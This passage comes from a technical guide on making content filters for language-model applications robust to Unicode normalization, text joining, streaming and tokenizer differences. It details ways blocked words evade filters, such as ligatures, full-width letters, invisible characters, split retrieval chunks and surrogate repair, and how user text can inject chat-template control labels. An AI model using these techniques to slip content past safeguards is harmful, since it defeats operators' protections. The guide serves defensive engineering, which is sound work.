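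Unicode has a mapping for this purpose called NFKC_Casefold. It combines NFKC with case folding, a variant of lower-casing meant for comparison, and also deletes characters that are ignorable by default. The Unicode Consortium builds the mapping by applying these three operations to each character repeatedly until the result stops changing, and publishes it in DerivedNormalizationProps.txt. The bold 𝐖 therefore maps directly to w. A program looks up each character once and then applies NFC to the whole string, because the replacements may contain marks that combine with adjacent characters.

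The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has addressed the same problem for user names and similar strings. Its first framework, stringprep, was published in 2002. Stringprep first maps characters, which includes deleting some and folding case, then normalizes the text, and finally checks for prohibited output.

PRECIS, the successor, keeps the check at the end. RFC 8264, which defines it, prescribes this order:

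1. Map full-width and half-width characters to their ordinary forms.
2. Apply any additional mappings.
3. Map upper case to lower case.
4. Normalize.
5. Apply the rules for right-to-left text.
6. Check that the string contains only permitted characters.

An application chooses a profile that sets details such as the normalization form. Case mapping precedes normalization here, so a profile that uses NFKC has the problem with *𝐖affle*. RFC 8264 notes this and recommends that programs repeat the rules until the string stops changing, and reject the string if it is still changing after three further rounds. AWS's loop needs no such limit because every pass shortens the text. A mapping can also lengthen text or change it back, so repeating it may never produce a stable string.

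NFKC_Casefold also deletes invisible characters, whereas PRECIS rejects most of them and permits the zero-width joiners only in certain contexts. Deletion is more convenient for a chat application that receives copied text. But NFKC_Casefold does no checking itself, so the developer has to make sure the filter runs on its output.

### Joining normalized strings

Every piece of a normalized string is normalized, but two normalized strings can form an unnormalized one when a program joins them. The Unicode Consortium gives three examples in its annex on normalization:

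| Form | First string | Second string | Correct result after joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFD | a, circumflex | dot below | a, dot below, circumflex |
| NFC | a | circumflex | â |
| NFC | Korean initial consonant ᄀ | vowel ᅡ, final consonant ᆨ | 각 |

In each case, both strings are already in the stated form, but joining them without normalizing the result leaves characters in the wrong order or uncombined. In general, N(*x* + *y*) does not always equal N(*x*) + N(*y*), where N means normalization and + means joining.

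The effect is confined to the area around the boundary. A program doesn't have to normalize the whole text again, only the part between two stable code points, which normalization never affects. For NFC and NFKC, a stable code point meets these conditions:

- Its combining class is 0.
- Normalization leaves it unchanged when it stands alone.
- It never combines with a previous or a following character.
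- It never changes when another character is added.

The last condition excludes some characters that look fully composed. The annex gives the example of ă, an a with a breve. If an ogonek (a small hook below the letter) follows it, NFC produces ą and a separate breve. The letter ą is stable.

To join two strings, the program normalizes the text from the last stable code point in the first string up to, but not including, the first stable code point in the second. Suppose the first string is *One cafe* and the second begins with an acute accent followed by a comma. Each letter in *cafe* can combine with some accent, so none is stable and the search goes back to the space. The program normalizes the space, *cafe* and the accent, and gets *café*. A faster method uses the annex's Quick_Check data and goes back only to the *e*, because it can start from any character that cannot combine with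 a previous one, even if that character may combine with a following one.

A joining function also has to handle characters from Unicode 16.0 that are in NFC on their own but change after certain others. In the annex's example, A and B are characters, and [BB], [AB] and [ABB] are single characters equivalent to those sequences. If the first string ends in A and the second begins with [BB], NFC combines them into [ABB]. If the first ends in B instead, the result is [BB] followed by B. A joining function that only checks for an accent at the start of the second string will miss both cases.

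### Templates and retrieved passages

A template joins strings for every request, and the tokenizer may normalize the result. For example, a filter may check two retrieved passages separately for *café* and find it in neither. If the first passage ends in *cafe*, the second begins with a combining acute accent, and the template places them directly one after the other, the model's input will contain *café* after NFC.

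The join can also damage the template's punctuation. Many templates mark the start of a message with a label in angle brackets. If the message begins with the combining overlay U+0338, NFC merges the closing bracket and the overlay into ≯ (U+226F), and the label loses its last character. Tokenizers often prevent this by recognizing their special markers before they normalize, but that doesn't protect labels written as ordinary text. A line break between the label and the message prevents the merge because it is a stable code point, as long as the template does not trim it.

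A forbidden word can also form without any normalization. Retrieval systems usually cut documents into passages of a fixed size, and a cut may fall inside a word. If one passage ends in *waf*, the next begins with *fle*, and the template joins them without a separator, each passes the filter on its own but the model receives *waffle*. Phrases are more exposed than single words because even a system that cuts only at spaces can split them.

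The most reliable fix is to run the filter on the string that the template has assembled. However, if the developer's own instructions contain the blocked word, as in "The waffle iron is broken, so do not accept orders for waffles", the filter would reject every request. It should therefore ignore a match that lies entirely within the developer's text, and count any match that includes at least one character from a user, a document or a tool.

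### Streamed text and the necessary overlap

Many applications display a model's answer while the model is still producing it. The output filter then receives the text in pieces and must pass or block each piece before the next one arrives. If it checks *One waf* and *fle, please* separately, it misses *waffle*.

The filter can prevent this by keeping the end of the previous text and placing it in front of the new piece. For plain string matching, it must keep the last *m* − 1 code points, where *m* is the number of code points in the longest blocklist entry. This is enough because a match that the filter has not yet found must include at least one new code point, so at most *m* − 1 of its code points lie in the old text. A shorter overlap could miss the longest entry if the cut comes just before its last code point.

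*Waffle* has six letters, so the filter keeps the last five code points of each piece. From *One waf* it keeps *e waf*. It then adds the next piece, *fle, please*, and finds the word in *e waffle, please*.

A filter that matches only whole words has to keep slightly more text. If the word ends exactly at the cut, only the next character shows whether it continues, as in *waffles*, so the filter has to keep the whole word and the character before it, or *m* + 1 code points.

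Keeping a copy is not enough if the filter has already passed the text on. The user may have read *waf* before the filter finds *waffle*. This hardly matters for a single harmless word, but if the text goes to a program that acts on it at once, the filter should hold back the end of each piece for as long as it could be the beginning of an entry. If *waffle* is the only entry, the filter holds back *waf* when it receives *One waf*, but can release all of *One tart*.

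All these lengths refer to text after the last rewriting step. If a later stage deletes zero-width spaces, the raw text may have a hundred of them between the two f's, and an overlap of five raw code points will be too short to include both letters. The overlap should come from the cleaned and normalized text, and the blocklist must be in the same form.

The normalizer also can't release the final e of *waffle* at a cut, because the next piece may begin with an accent that belongs to it. In theory, there is no limit to how many characters it may have to hold. The annex describes a digit 2 followed by 10,000 umlauts and a dot below. The dot belongs directly after the digit, so a program has to read 10,003 characters, including the one that ends the sequence, before it can output the result.

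Unicode's Stream-Safe Text Format allows at most 30 consecutive characters with a combining class above 0, counted after NFKD. If a text has more, the conversion inserts an invisible character, the combining grapheme joiner (U+034F), which has class 0 and stops marks from moving past it. Ordinary text never comes near this limit. For a letter with accents, the normalizer therefore holds at most 31 code points, the letter and 30 marks. With the overlap of five for *waffle*, the pipeline keeps at most 36. Korean letters and a few others have class 0 but can still combine with the character before them, so the normalizer has to wait for those too.

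When the conversion inserts a joiner, the new text is no longer canonically equivalent to the original. Two services may also get different strings if one converts before normalizing and the other converts after. A later cleaning stage that deletes invisible characters will remove the joiner and restore the long sequence, so the deletion has to happen before the conversion.

Splitting text into pieces can also divide a single character. The é in *café* is the bytes C3 A9 in UTF-8. If a piece ends after C3, a decoder that treats each piece as a complete text will report an error or insert a replacement character. An incremental decoder keeps the C3 until the next piece arrives. In Java, a cut can separate the two surrogates of an emoji. A filter that deletes unpaired surrogates from every piece would destroy the emoji. A filter that lets them through would allow two surrogates to form a tag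 character when the pieces are joined.

Some rules can match text of any length. A regular expression for *order*, followed by any amount of text and then *waffle*, can match across an entire conversation, so no fixed overlap is long enough. The filter has to store how far the match has progressed, or the developer has to limit the distance between the two words.

A trained classifier has no list of entries from which to calculate an overlap, so developers usually choose a number of tokens, *v*, and split long text into windows that overlap by that amount. Every passage of up to *v* + 1 tokens then lies completely within at least one window. For example, if windows of 400 tokens overlap by 99, any passage of 100 tokens appears whole in at least one of them. An unwanted request of 300 tokens may be split so that no window contains all of it, and the developer can find out how well the classifier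 recognises the parts only by testing it.

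## How tokenizers rewrite text before the model sees it

The tokenizer is usually the last stage that can rewrite a message before the model reads it, and some tokenizers change the text more than others. These differences also affect trained classifiers, which have their own tokenizers.

### From a string to a list of numbers

After the optional normalizer runs, the pre-tokenizer splits the text into pieces, and no token can cross a boundary between pieces. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer always separates *we'll* into *we* and *'ll*, and GPT-4's splits 1337 into 133 and 7 (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, *TokSuite*, 2025).

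The core algorithm divides each piece into units from a fixed vocabulary. The most common one is byte-pair encoding (BPE). During training it starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often, and it records the merges in order. To encode new text, it applies the same merges again. Suppose the training produced only four merges: w + a, f + f, l + e, and wa + ff. The word *waffle* then goes through these stages:

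| Merge applied | Units |
|---|---|
| None | w, a, f, f, l, e |
| w + a | wa, f, f, l, e |
| f + f | wa, ff, l, e |
| l + e | wa, ff, le |
| wa + ff | waff, le |

If the customer's message spells *waffle* with the ligature ﬄ and the tokenizer has no normalizer, only the first merge applies. The tokenizer then outputs *wa*, *ﬄ* and *e*, and the plain spelling produces none of these units.

Two other algorithms are WordPiece, which looks for the longest units in its vocabulary, and Unigram, which chooses the most probable way to divide the text. In all three cases, the tokenizer finally looks up each unit's ID number, which the model uses to fetch a list of values that represents the unit in its calculations.

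A tokenizer also needs a rule for characters missing from its vocabulary. Some tokenizers replace them all with a single "unknown" token, which erases the differences between them. Altıntaş and colleagues mention that the tokenizer of Google's T5 model cannot represent curly braces, which makes the model a poor choice for many programming languages. Other tokenizers encode missing characters as their UTF-8 bytes, which loses no information.

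### SentencePiece and its own version of NFKC

SentencePiece is a tokenizer library from Google that offers both BPE and Unigram. Kudo and Richardson (2018), in *SentencePiece*, explain that it normalizes text with NFKC by default, for example to turn the full-width Latin letters in Japanese text into ASCII. It also replaces each space with a visible marker, ▁ (U+2581), so that it can restore the spaces later. They call the method lossless, in the following sense:

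Decode(Encode(N(*s*))) = N(*s*)

Decoding thus returns the normalized text, not the original.

SentencePiece implements its rules as a table of string replacements and always applies the longest one that matches. Such a table handles single characters well but can't easily sort combining marks by class, so the library covers only a subset of NFKC. A letter with several accents in an unusual order may keep that order, whereas a complete normalizer would change it. The default rules also treat spaces differently from NFKC. Unicode's guarantees for the four standard forms therefore don't automatically apply to SentencePiece, even where its documentation uses the term "NFKC".

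SentencePiece's *Use custom normalization rule* lists the settings that a model's developer can choose during training:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| nmt_nfkc (default) | NFKC rules with extra rules for spaces |
| nfkc | NFKC rules |
| nmt_nfkc_cf | Default rules and case folding |
| nfkc_cf | NFKC rules and case folding |
| identity | No normalization |

The library's name therefore doesn't reveal whether a particular model's tokenizer normalizes text. Developers can also write custom rules, including rules that delete characters. Because the tokenizer runs after the filter, such a rule can restore a blocked word that the deleted characters had disguised. The command-line tool `spm_normalize` applies a model file's rules to any text, so a reviewer can see the result.

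SentencePiece stores its normalization rules in the model file. Kudo and Richardson chose this design because NFKC can give different results in different Unicode versions, and they wanted the same model file to behave the same everywhere. This is convenient for a filter, because the normalizer that runs before it should never have older Unicode data than the tokenizer. The tokenizer's rules stay fixed with the model, while the normalizer gets newer data with each software update.

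According to Hugging Face's *LLM Course*, T5's tokenizer ignores the second of two consecutive spaces. If a hotel's filter searches for "room 6" with one space, it lets the phrase through when it has two, but T5 receives the same tokens either way. The filter should therefore reduce repeated spaces to one before it searches.

### BERT: lower case and no accents

BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, is the basis of many text classifiers. Its normalizer has four options, which Hugging Face's *Normalizers* describes:

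- It removes control characters and replaces every kind of white space with an ordinary space.
- It puts spaces around Chinese characters.
- It removes accents.
- It converts text to lower case.

If the developer doesn't set BERT's option to strip accents, it takes the same value as the option to lowercase text. The uncased version of BERT therefore turns *Héllo WORLD* into *hello world*.

These changes remove accents, which NFKC keeps. The French words *pêche* (peach) and *péché* (sin) both become *peche*, so a classifier built on this version of BERT has to use context to tell them apart. NFKC converts full-width letters to ordinary ones, but none of the four options does.

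Python's `str.casefold` only folds case, so it turns a full-width Ａ into a full-width ａ, not a plain a. The Hugging Face page incorrectly states that the function uses NFKC, a small error that could mislead someone writing a matching filter.

### Byte-level BPE without a normalizer

OpenAI introduced byte-level BPE with GPT-2. It starts from the 256 possible byte values, so it can encode any text and, as Hugging Face points out, needs no unknown token. The tokenizer displays each byte as a visible character, which leaves plain English letters unchanged but makes other scripts illegible to anyone inspecting the tokens.

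Byte-pair encoding (BPE) does not require normalization. In OpenAI's tokenizer library tiktoken, the function for ordinary text passes the string to BPE unchanged. It rewrites the string only if that fails because the string contains surrogates, in which case it converts the string to UTF-16 and back. This joins each pair of surrogates into the character they encode and replaces any unpaired surrogate with U+FFFD.

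Tiktoken's repair of surrogate pairs can cause an order error when a filter runs first. A Python string may contain the two surrogates of the smiling cat emoji, D83D and DE3A, as separate code points. A filter that searches the string for the emoji's code point, U+1F63A, doesn't find it, but tiktoken then joins the surrogates and the model receives the emoji. The application should repair surrogates before the filter runs.

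### One full-width word in two tokenizers

Kudo and Richardson show how a SentencePiece model with a vocabulary of 1,000 units splits "Hello world." If a user types the first word in full-width letters, the normalizer's default rules convert them to plain letters, so the rest of the tokenizer receives the same string as before.

| Input | Units in the SentencePiece model | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
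| Hello world. | ▁He, ll, o, ▁world, . | 151, 88, 21, 887, 6 |
| Ｈｅｌｌｏ world. | ▁He, ll, o, ▁world, . | 151, 88, 21, 887, 6 |

The model has no means of telling the two messages apart.

ByT5, a variant of T5, uses bytes as its units and doesn't merge them. Its vocabulary has only 259 tokens. For the first word it produces:

| Word | Units in a byte tokenizer | Number of units |
|---|---|---|
| Hello | 48, 65, 6C, 6C, 6F | 5 |
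| Ｈｅｌｌｏ | EF BC A8, EF BD 85, EF BD 8C, EF BD 8C, EF BD 8F | 15 |

The two lists have no byte in common. A byte-level BPE tokenizer would merge some of the 15 bytes, depending on how often its training text contained full-width letters, but the resulting tokens would still differ from those for the plain word. The model has to learn from its training data that the two spellings mean the same thing.

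Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models with about a billion parameters each, identical except for the tokenizer, and tested them on simple multiple-choice questions in plain and altered text. When the text contained styled Unicode characters, such as letters in circles, the accuracy of 13 models was 51% to 61% lower than on plain text. The other model used XGLM's tokenizer, which applies NFKC, and its accuracy was only 11% lower.

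Because the models differed only in their tokenizers, this is good evidence that the normalizer caused the difference. The percentages come from small models and shouldn't be applied to current commercial ones, although the researchers found only modest improvements in larger models that others had trained for much longer. They also note that NFKC prevents XGLM's tokenizer from faithfully representing styled text or producing it.

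### What current model families do

Many publishers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, release a `tokenizer.json` file that contains the normalizer's settings. The following table lists these settings for six model families, with the date of the evidence.

| Family | Normalizer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | NFC | Configuration file, September 2026 |
| Llama | None in the standard tokenizer class | Hugging Face, December 2025 |
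| Gemma 3 | Replaces one string with another; no Unicode form | Hugging Face, December 2025 |
| Mistral (Tekken tokenizer) | Probably no NFKC; NFC unconfirmed | Test results of Altıntaş and colleagues, December 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Unconfirmed | Check the file of the release in use |
| gpt-oss | None | Published tiktoken encoding, August 2025 |

The entries for Llama and Gemma come from Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025), which describes a new version of the company's main software library. In earlier versions, developers had to search stored files to find out how a tokenizer normalized text, but now each model's class specifies this. A particular release can still have its own settings, so the file that comes with the model is more reliable than the class.

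The styled-text experiment gives indirect evidence that Mistral's Tekken tokenizer doesn't apply NFKC. The model with that tokenizer lost 54% of its accuracy, which would be hard to explain if the tokenizer had applied NFKC. The experiment can't show whether a tokenizer applies NFC, because NFC leaves styled letters unchanged. The model with Qwen 3's tokenizer, which is configured to apply NFC, lost 57%.

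OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss uses a tiktoken encoding called o200k_harmony. A forum answer in *Doesn't gpt-oss use tiktoken?* explains that the Hugging Face copy stores the same vocabulary in a different format.

*Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (2026) reports that some widely used programs, including llama.cpp and ollama, ignore the setting in Qwen's configuration file that specifies NFC. An operator can avoid this problem by applying NFC before the filter, because the model then receives the same string whether or not the software normalizes it again.

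Developers of closed models, which run only on their owners' servers, generally don't publish every step that text goes through before it reaches the model. OpenAI discloses more than most. According to *What is o200k Harmony?* (2025), a blog post by the cloud computing company Modal, OpenAI released the o200k_harmony encoding with gpt-oss and GPT-5, and GPT-4o uses an earlier published encoding. Anyone can use the tiktoken library to see how these encodings divide a string, but not whether OpenAI's servers change the string before tokenizing it. A model's successor may also use a different encoding.

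### Reserved tokens

Some tokens, called special or control tokens, serve a function in the model's input rather than standing for text that a user would normally write. Qwen's *Key Concepts* lists one that marks the start of each speaker's turn, one that marks its end, and one that separates documents in the training data. Each special token has a reserved number in the vocabulary.

A reserved token also has a written form, usually a short label in angle brackets. The chat template combines the conversation and these labels into a single string, and the tokenizer then converts each label to its reserved number. If a user's message contains the same label, perhaps because the user is asking how chat templates work, the tokenizer may convert that too. The model then receives a turn boundary that the application did not intend.

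Normalization complicates the search for these labels. Hugging Face's library keeps reserved tokens in a list of "added tokens", along with any extra words that a developer has added to the vocabulary. Each entry has a setting called `normalized`, which Hugging Face's *Added Tokens* explains. If it is true, the library looks for the token in the normalized text. If it is false, the library looks in the text as it arrived. The order is as follows:

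1. The library finds the added tokens whose setting is false and cuts the text at these points.
2. The normalizer rewrites the remaining pieces.
3. The library searches the rewritten pieces for the added tokens whose setting is true.
4. The pre-tokenizer and the core algorithm process whatever is left.

fastokens, an independent program that reads the same file format, likewise matches added tokens first and normalizes only the text between them.

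Suppose a developer adds the token *[menu]* to a tokenizer that applies NFKC, and a user types *［menu］* with full-width brackets. If `normalized` is true, NFKC converts the brackets to ASCII and the library recognizes the token, but a filter that searched the original message for *[menu]* would have missed it. If `normalized` is false, the library finds no match in the original text, and the tokenizer splits the text into ordinary tokens.

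The `normalized` setting defaults to true for ordinary added tokens and false for special ones. The default for special tokens is sensible because it stops the normalizer from turning other characters into a special token. A special token with the wrong setting can also fail to work where it should. *Disable normalization for special tokens*, by the Hugging Face employee lewtun, describes this fault in the tokenizer of Mistral-7B-v0.1. When the end-of-text marker came directly after a full stop, the tokenizer produced three ordinary tokens in its place. Setting `normalized` to false for all special tokens fixed the problem.

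### Encoding user text without reserved tokens

An application can prevent user text from producing reserved tokens by turning off their recognition for that text. The tokenizer then splits a label in angle brackets into ordinary tokens, as it would any other string. The model receives the label as text instead of as the reserved token's number, so it can still answer a question about chat templates.

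In tiktoken, the function for ordinary text always encodes a special token's label as ordinary text. The general encoding function by default stops with an error if the text contains such a label, according to *encode method*, the documentation for a Dart version of the library. A developer can instead tell it to encode the label as ordinary text or, for trusted text, as the special token. The error is a safe default, but an application that doesn't handle it will fail on a harmless question about templates that includes a label.

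The defence works only if the tokenizer can tell the application's labels from the user's. It can't do so if the template has already joined everything into one string. The application therefore has to encode the parts separately:

1. It takes the reserved number for the start of the turn from the vocabulary.
2. It encodes the user's message with recognition switched off.
3. It adds the reserved number for the end of the turn.
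4. It joins the three lists of numbers.

Retrieved documents and tool results need the same treatment, since strangers may have written them. Encoding each part separately also means the normalizer runs on each part alone, so an accent at the start of a message can't combine with the template text before it.

The result may differ slightly from what the model saw in training, because BPE can merge characters across a boundary only if it receives both sides as one string. This matters little where a reserved token marks the boundary, because no merge can cross it. The developer should still compare the numbers with those from the model's own template for a few ordinary conversations.

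The defence is also limited because a model can recognize a label from its spelling, just as it can recognize a word that a user has spelled out letter by letter. Switching off the reserved number removes the signal the model was trained on, but it does not guarantee that the model will ignore the written label.

### When the classifier's tokenizer differs from the model's

If the classifier's normalizer differs from the model's, the two can work on different text even when the application sends them the identical string. The message *One waﬄe, please*, with the ligature, shows the possible combinations:

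| Classifier's tokenizer | Model's tokenizer | Classifier judges | Model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFKC | NFKC | waffle | waffle |
| NFKC | None | waffle | waﬄe |
| None | NFKC | waﬄe | waffle |
| None | None | waﬄe | waﬄe |

The combination in the third row is the most dangerous. The classifier has to recognize the word from a spelling that may be rare in its training data, while the model receives the plain word. This is an order error, even though the application's own code contains no normalizer. The application can fix it by applying NFKC to the message before sending it to the classifier or the model.

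In the second row, the classifier receives simpler text than the model does. This usually helps it find unwanted words, but it can't assess anything that depends on a distinction lost in the simplification, such as the exponent in 2⁵.

Accent removal and unknown tokens create a similar gap. If a classifier's vocabulary has no full-width letters and no byte fallback, it may map two different full-width words to the same unknown token. The classifier then has no basis for accepting one word and rejecting the other, however well it was trained, but a byte-level model behind it can still distinguish them.

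Different vocabularies can still cause disagreement in the first and last rows, but the normalizer settings are worth checking first, since a developer can compare them exactly.

### A parity test for two tokenizers

A parity test gives two stages the same inputs and checks whether both handle them the same way. The right comparison depends on whether the stages share a vocabulary.

Two programs meant to run the same tokenizer should return identical token IDs for every input. This is worth testing because developers often have to rebuild a normalizer in another programming language. *Crate spm_precompiled* describes code whose only purpose is to read SentencePiece's stored rules exactly as SentencePiece does. In Microsoft's library for .NET, a comment in *SentencePieceNormalizationStep.cs* notes that one kind of replacement rule is only "approximated" by another setting. A test is the easiest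 way to find out whether such an approximation is harmless.

For a classifier and a language model with different vocabularies, the numbers mean nothing to each other. A developer can instead test which spellings each tokenizer merges. If a tokenizer returns the same numbers for *ﬁne* with a ligature and *fine* without one, the model behind it can't tell them apart. This short program does so for five pairs:

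```python
from transformers import AutoTokenizer

PAIRS = [("cafe\u0301", "caf\u00e9"), ("\uFB01ne", "fine"),
         ("\uFF28ello", "Hello"), ("caf\u00e9", "cafe"),
         ("HELLO", "hello")]

def merged(name):
    tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
    ids = lambda s: tok.encode(s, add_special_tokens=False)
    return [ids(a) == ids(b) for a, b in PAIRS]

print(merged("path/to/classifier"))
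print(merged("path/to/model"))
```

The rules described above predict these results:

| Normalizer | Two spellings of *café* | *ﬁne*, *fine* | *Ｈello*, *Hello* | *café*, *cafe* | *HELLO*, *hello* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Different | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| NFC | Same | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| NFKC | Same | Same | Same | Different | Different |
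| BERT, ignoring case | Same | Different | Different | Same | Same |

If the two printed lists differ, the classifier and the model handle at least one kind of rewriting differently. If the lists match, this shows only that they handle these five pairs the same way. A fuller set would include repeated spaces, invisible characters, several accents in an unusual order, and a character from the newest version of Unicode. The developer should also check that a match doesn't come from two unknown tokens.

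Where the normalizer is accessible, its output is easier to interpret than the token IDs. In Hugging Face's library, the function `normalize_str` returns the rewritten text. Decoding the tokens is less reliable because some tokenizers, including BERT's, can't restore the original text.

Long inputs are also worth including in the test. PyTorch's wrapper for tiktoken splits long text after a fixed number of characters and encodes the pieces separately, so the tokens near a split may differ from those produced by encoding the whole text at once.

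Testing tokenizers only on ordinary text can miss differences between them. On the page for Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3, someone had proposed replacing the model's custom tokenizer with one in the standard Hugging Face format. In July 2026, an independent tester ran 1,016 strings through both and got the same token numbers. But the replacement accepted the setting that switches off reserved tokens and then ignored it, so when a message contained the text of the end-of-message label, it returned the reserved number, whereas the original split the label into ordinary tokens. The replacement also lacked a chat template. The tester advised keeping the original as the default until both problems were fixed.

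The tester also published a shorter version with 70 strings. It checks the template and the reserved tokens separately, which makes it a good example for others. It is a weak test of normalization, because its 64 random strings contain only ASCII, two Chinese characters and an emoji, which no normalization form changes. One of the six fixed strings has a decomposed é, so the test could detect a missing NFC step, but no string contains a ligature or a full-width letter.

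A developer who uses a closed model usually can't see its tokens. If the service reports how many tokens a message contained, the developer can send both spellings of a pair and compare the counts. Different counts show that the service doesn't merge the two spellings, but equal counts are inconclusive because different strings can have the same number of tokens.

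## Language models that understand text no normalizer maps

A language model can understand a spelling that its tokenizer leaves unchanged. If a customer orders a *ｗａｆｆｌｅ* in full-width letters and no stage applies NFKC, the model may well still take the order. A reviewer can therefore find every normalizer in a pipeline and still not know which spellings the model understands.

### Published tables and learned associations

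A normalizer looks characters up in a published table, so it treats every message the same way and anyone can work out in advance what the table covers. For example, a program could list every string that NFKC turns into *waffle*, because each letter has a fixed number of variants and none of these strings is longer than six code points.

A language model learns without such a table, by adjusting its internal values during training to predict the next token better. If *wafle* and *waffle* both tend to occur near syrup and breakfast, treating them alike improves its predictions. Its training text probably contains many odd spellings, some of them deliberate. *Data interference* (2025), a study of emojis and lookalike characters in text collections, gives examples of the word *love* written with lookalikes. NFKC doesn't convert Cyrillic or Greek lookalikes to Latin letters, but a model trained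 on enough of them can learn what they mean.

This changes the condition on classes of strings. Two names either open the same file or they don't, whereas two spellings can lead a model to answers that are more or less similar. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, measure how far a model's results for two inputs differ as a distance *d*. A developer could use the same idea for spellings and count *s* and *t* as alike if

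*d*(C(*s*), C(*t*)) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest difference the developer is willing to ignore. But this rule doesn't sort strings into classes. If *s* is within ε of *t*, and *t* is within ε of *u*, then *s* and *u* can be as much as 2ε apart. In the series *waffle*, *wafle*, *wale*, *whale*, each word could pass for a typing error for the one before it, yet nobody who orders a waffle wants a whale.

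A comparison key K sorts strings into classes, so no key can match the model exactly. A key that merges every neighbouring pair in the series also merges *waffle* with *whale*. To keep those two words apart, the key must separate at least one neighbouring pair, perhaps two spellings that the model hardly distinguishes.

The right place for the cut also depends on context. A model may read *wale* as a misspelt *waffle* in a breakfast order, but in a question about corduroy it will probably take the word to mean a ridge in the cloth.

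### Does a missing normalizer keep a model from reading a text?

It is tempting to conclude that a model can't read full-width or circled letters if its tokenizer doesn't normalize them. The styled-text experiment by Altıntaş and colleagues seems to support this, because the 13 models without NFKC lost more than half their accuracy. But those were small models that had trained on only about 100 billion tokens. The researchers also tested published models from the families that supplied the tokenizers:

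| Tokenizer family | Accuracy lost by the small research model | Accuracy lost by a published model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 57% | 30% (Qwen3-8B-Base) |
| Gemma 2 | 57% | 37% (Gemma-2-2B) |
| Llama 3.2 | 59% | 53% (Llama-3.2-3B) |

Qwen's tokenizer applies only NFC, which leaves styled letters unchanged, yet Qwen3-8B-Base kept 70% of its accuracy on text written in them. We therefore can't conclude that a model doesn't understand styled letters just because its tokenizer doesn't convert them to plain ones. Some of the remaining accuracy must come from guessing, since the questions were multiple choice, but guessing doesn't explain why the published model did so much better than the small one.

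Size alone doesn't explain it either. When the researchers trained models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the same data with the Llama tokenizer, the losses were 57%, 59% and 60%. Longer or more varied training is a more likely cause. Gemma-2-2B, for example, was trained on 2 trillion tokens. But the published models also differ in other ways, and the researchers warn against direct comparisons.

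It is also unsafe to assume that a model will cope with unusual text because its tokenizer applies NFKC. On six kinds of styling that NFKC removes, the model with XGLM's tokenizer lost 9% of its accuracy on average, while the others lost 58% to 67%. On six changes that NFKC does not undo, including upside-down letters, added accents and hyphens between letters, XGLM's tokenizer did worst of all 14, with an average loss of 53%.

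Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) give a more striking counterexample in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*. They wanted to stop candidates in online exams from copying questions into a chatbot, so they inserted invisible characters that none of the four normalization forms removes throughout the text. On school maths problems, DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%. Qwen3-30B's fell from 95.6% to 57.5%, and the Llama models could hardly solve any of the problems.

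The rest of the prompt mattered almost as much as the model. Qwen3-30B solved only 22.3% of the problems when the prompt included a long, irrelevant introduction with the same kind of invisible characters, but 72.8% when the prompt instead told it to remove the unwanted characters first. A developer who tests a spelling in one prompt therefore can't assume that the model will interpret it the same way in another.

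Qwen3-30B often began its answer by writing out a clean version of the problem in whole words, not letter by letter. Zhuo and colleagues suspect that it had already understood the words by then. They found that parts of the network concentrated on the visible characters, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular chat models recognise some lookalike characters and replace them with the originals, but fail to recognise others that people read easily. The paper tested this by asking the models about a character, so the results may understate how well they interpret the same character inside a familiar word.

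Human readers cannot reliably judge what a model will understand either. *À la recherche du sens perdu* (2025) reports that models can interpret some strings that are illegible to an untrained person. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) notes that respelled text can pass a naive keyword filter and still be clear to a modern model.

### Misspellings and unusual segmentation

Models have become much more tolerant of misspellings. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) summarises earlier research, including a 2018 study in which noisy text badly degraded the performance of common neural models and more recent tests in which GPT-4 approached human tolerance. Even in 2018, training on noisy text helped.

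How much misspellings matter depends on the task. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families on five multilingual tasks with typing-error rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. On the simplest task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen's results hardly changed at 10%, and the OLMo models lost less than 10 percentage points even at 70%. Results on maths problems fell much more. Identifying a message's topic is closer to the simple task, so a model may recognise the topic of text that is too garbled for it to reason about.

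Unusual characters also change how the tokenizer divides a word. A soft hyphen inside *waffle*, for instance, rules out any token that spans the letters on either side of it. To study the effect of division alone, researchers keep the text the same and choose different tokens for it. The small BPE vocabulary that encodes *waffle* as *waff* and *le* could also represent it as *wa*, *ff* and *le*, although the tokenizer would never produce that division.

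Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three chat models such alternative divisions on 20 English-language benchmarks. The models kept most of their performance:

| Model | Random division | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models had never been trained on text split in these ways, yet some tasks became easier. Llama counted letters correctly in 73.5% of cases when given single characters, compared with 66.5% when given normal tokens.

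The researchers traced this tolerance to the training stage in which a model learns to follow instructions. Before this stage, a model treats an unusual division as a misspelling and imitates it, so its output soon turns into nonsense. After it, the model still seems to detect misspellings but answers fluently. A classifier built from a model without this stage may therefore respond differently from the chat model whose input it screens, even if both come from the same family.

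The results for English don't carry over to every language. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the experiment in 27 languages with six tasks. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.7% of its performance on average, Qwen3-8B 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B 9.9%. Losses were largest in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many pieces. Additional training on varied splits reduced the losses, and training on English alone helped the other languages too. A developer who tests a filter only in English will probably misjudge how the filter and the model treat unusual text in, say, Turkish.

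### DeBERTa-ConPara: cleaning the input or the training text

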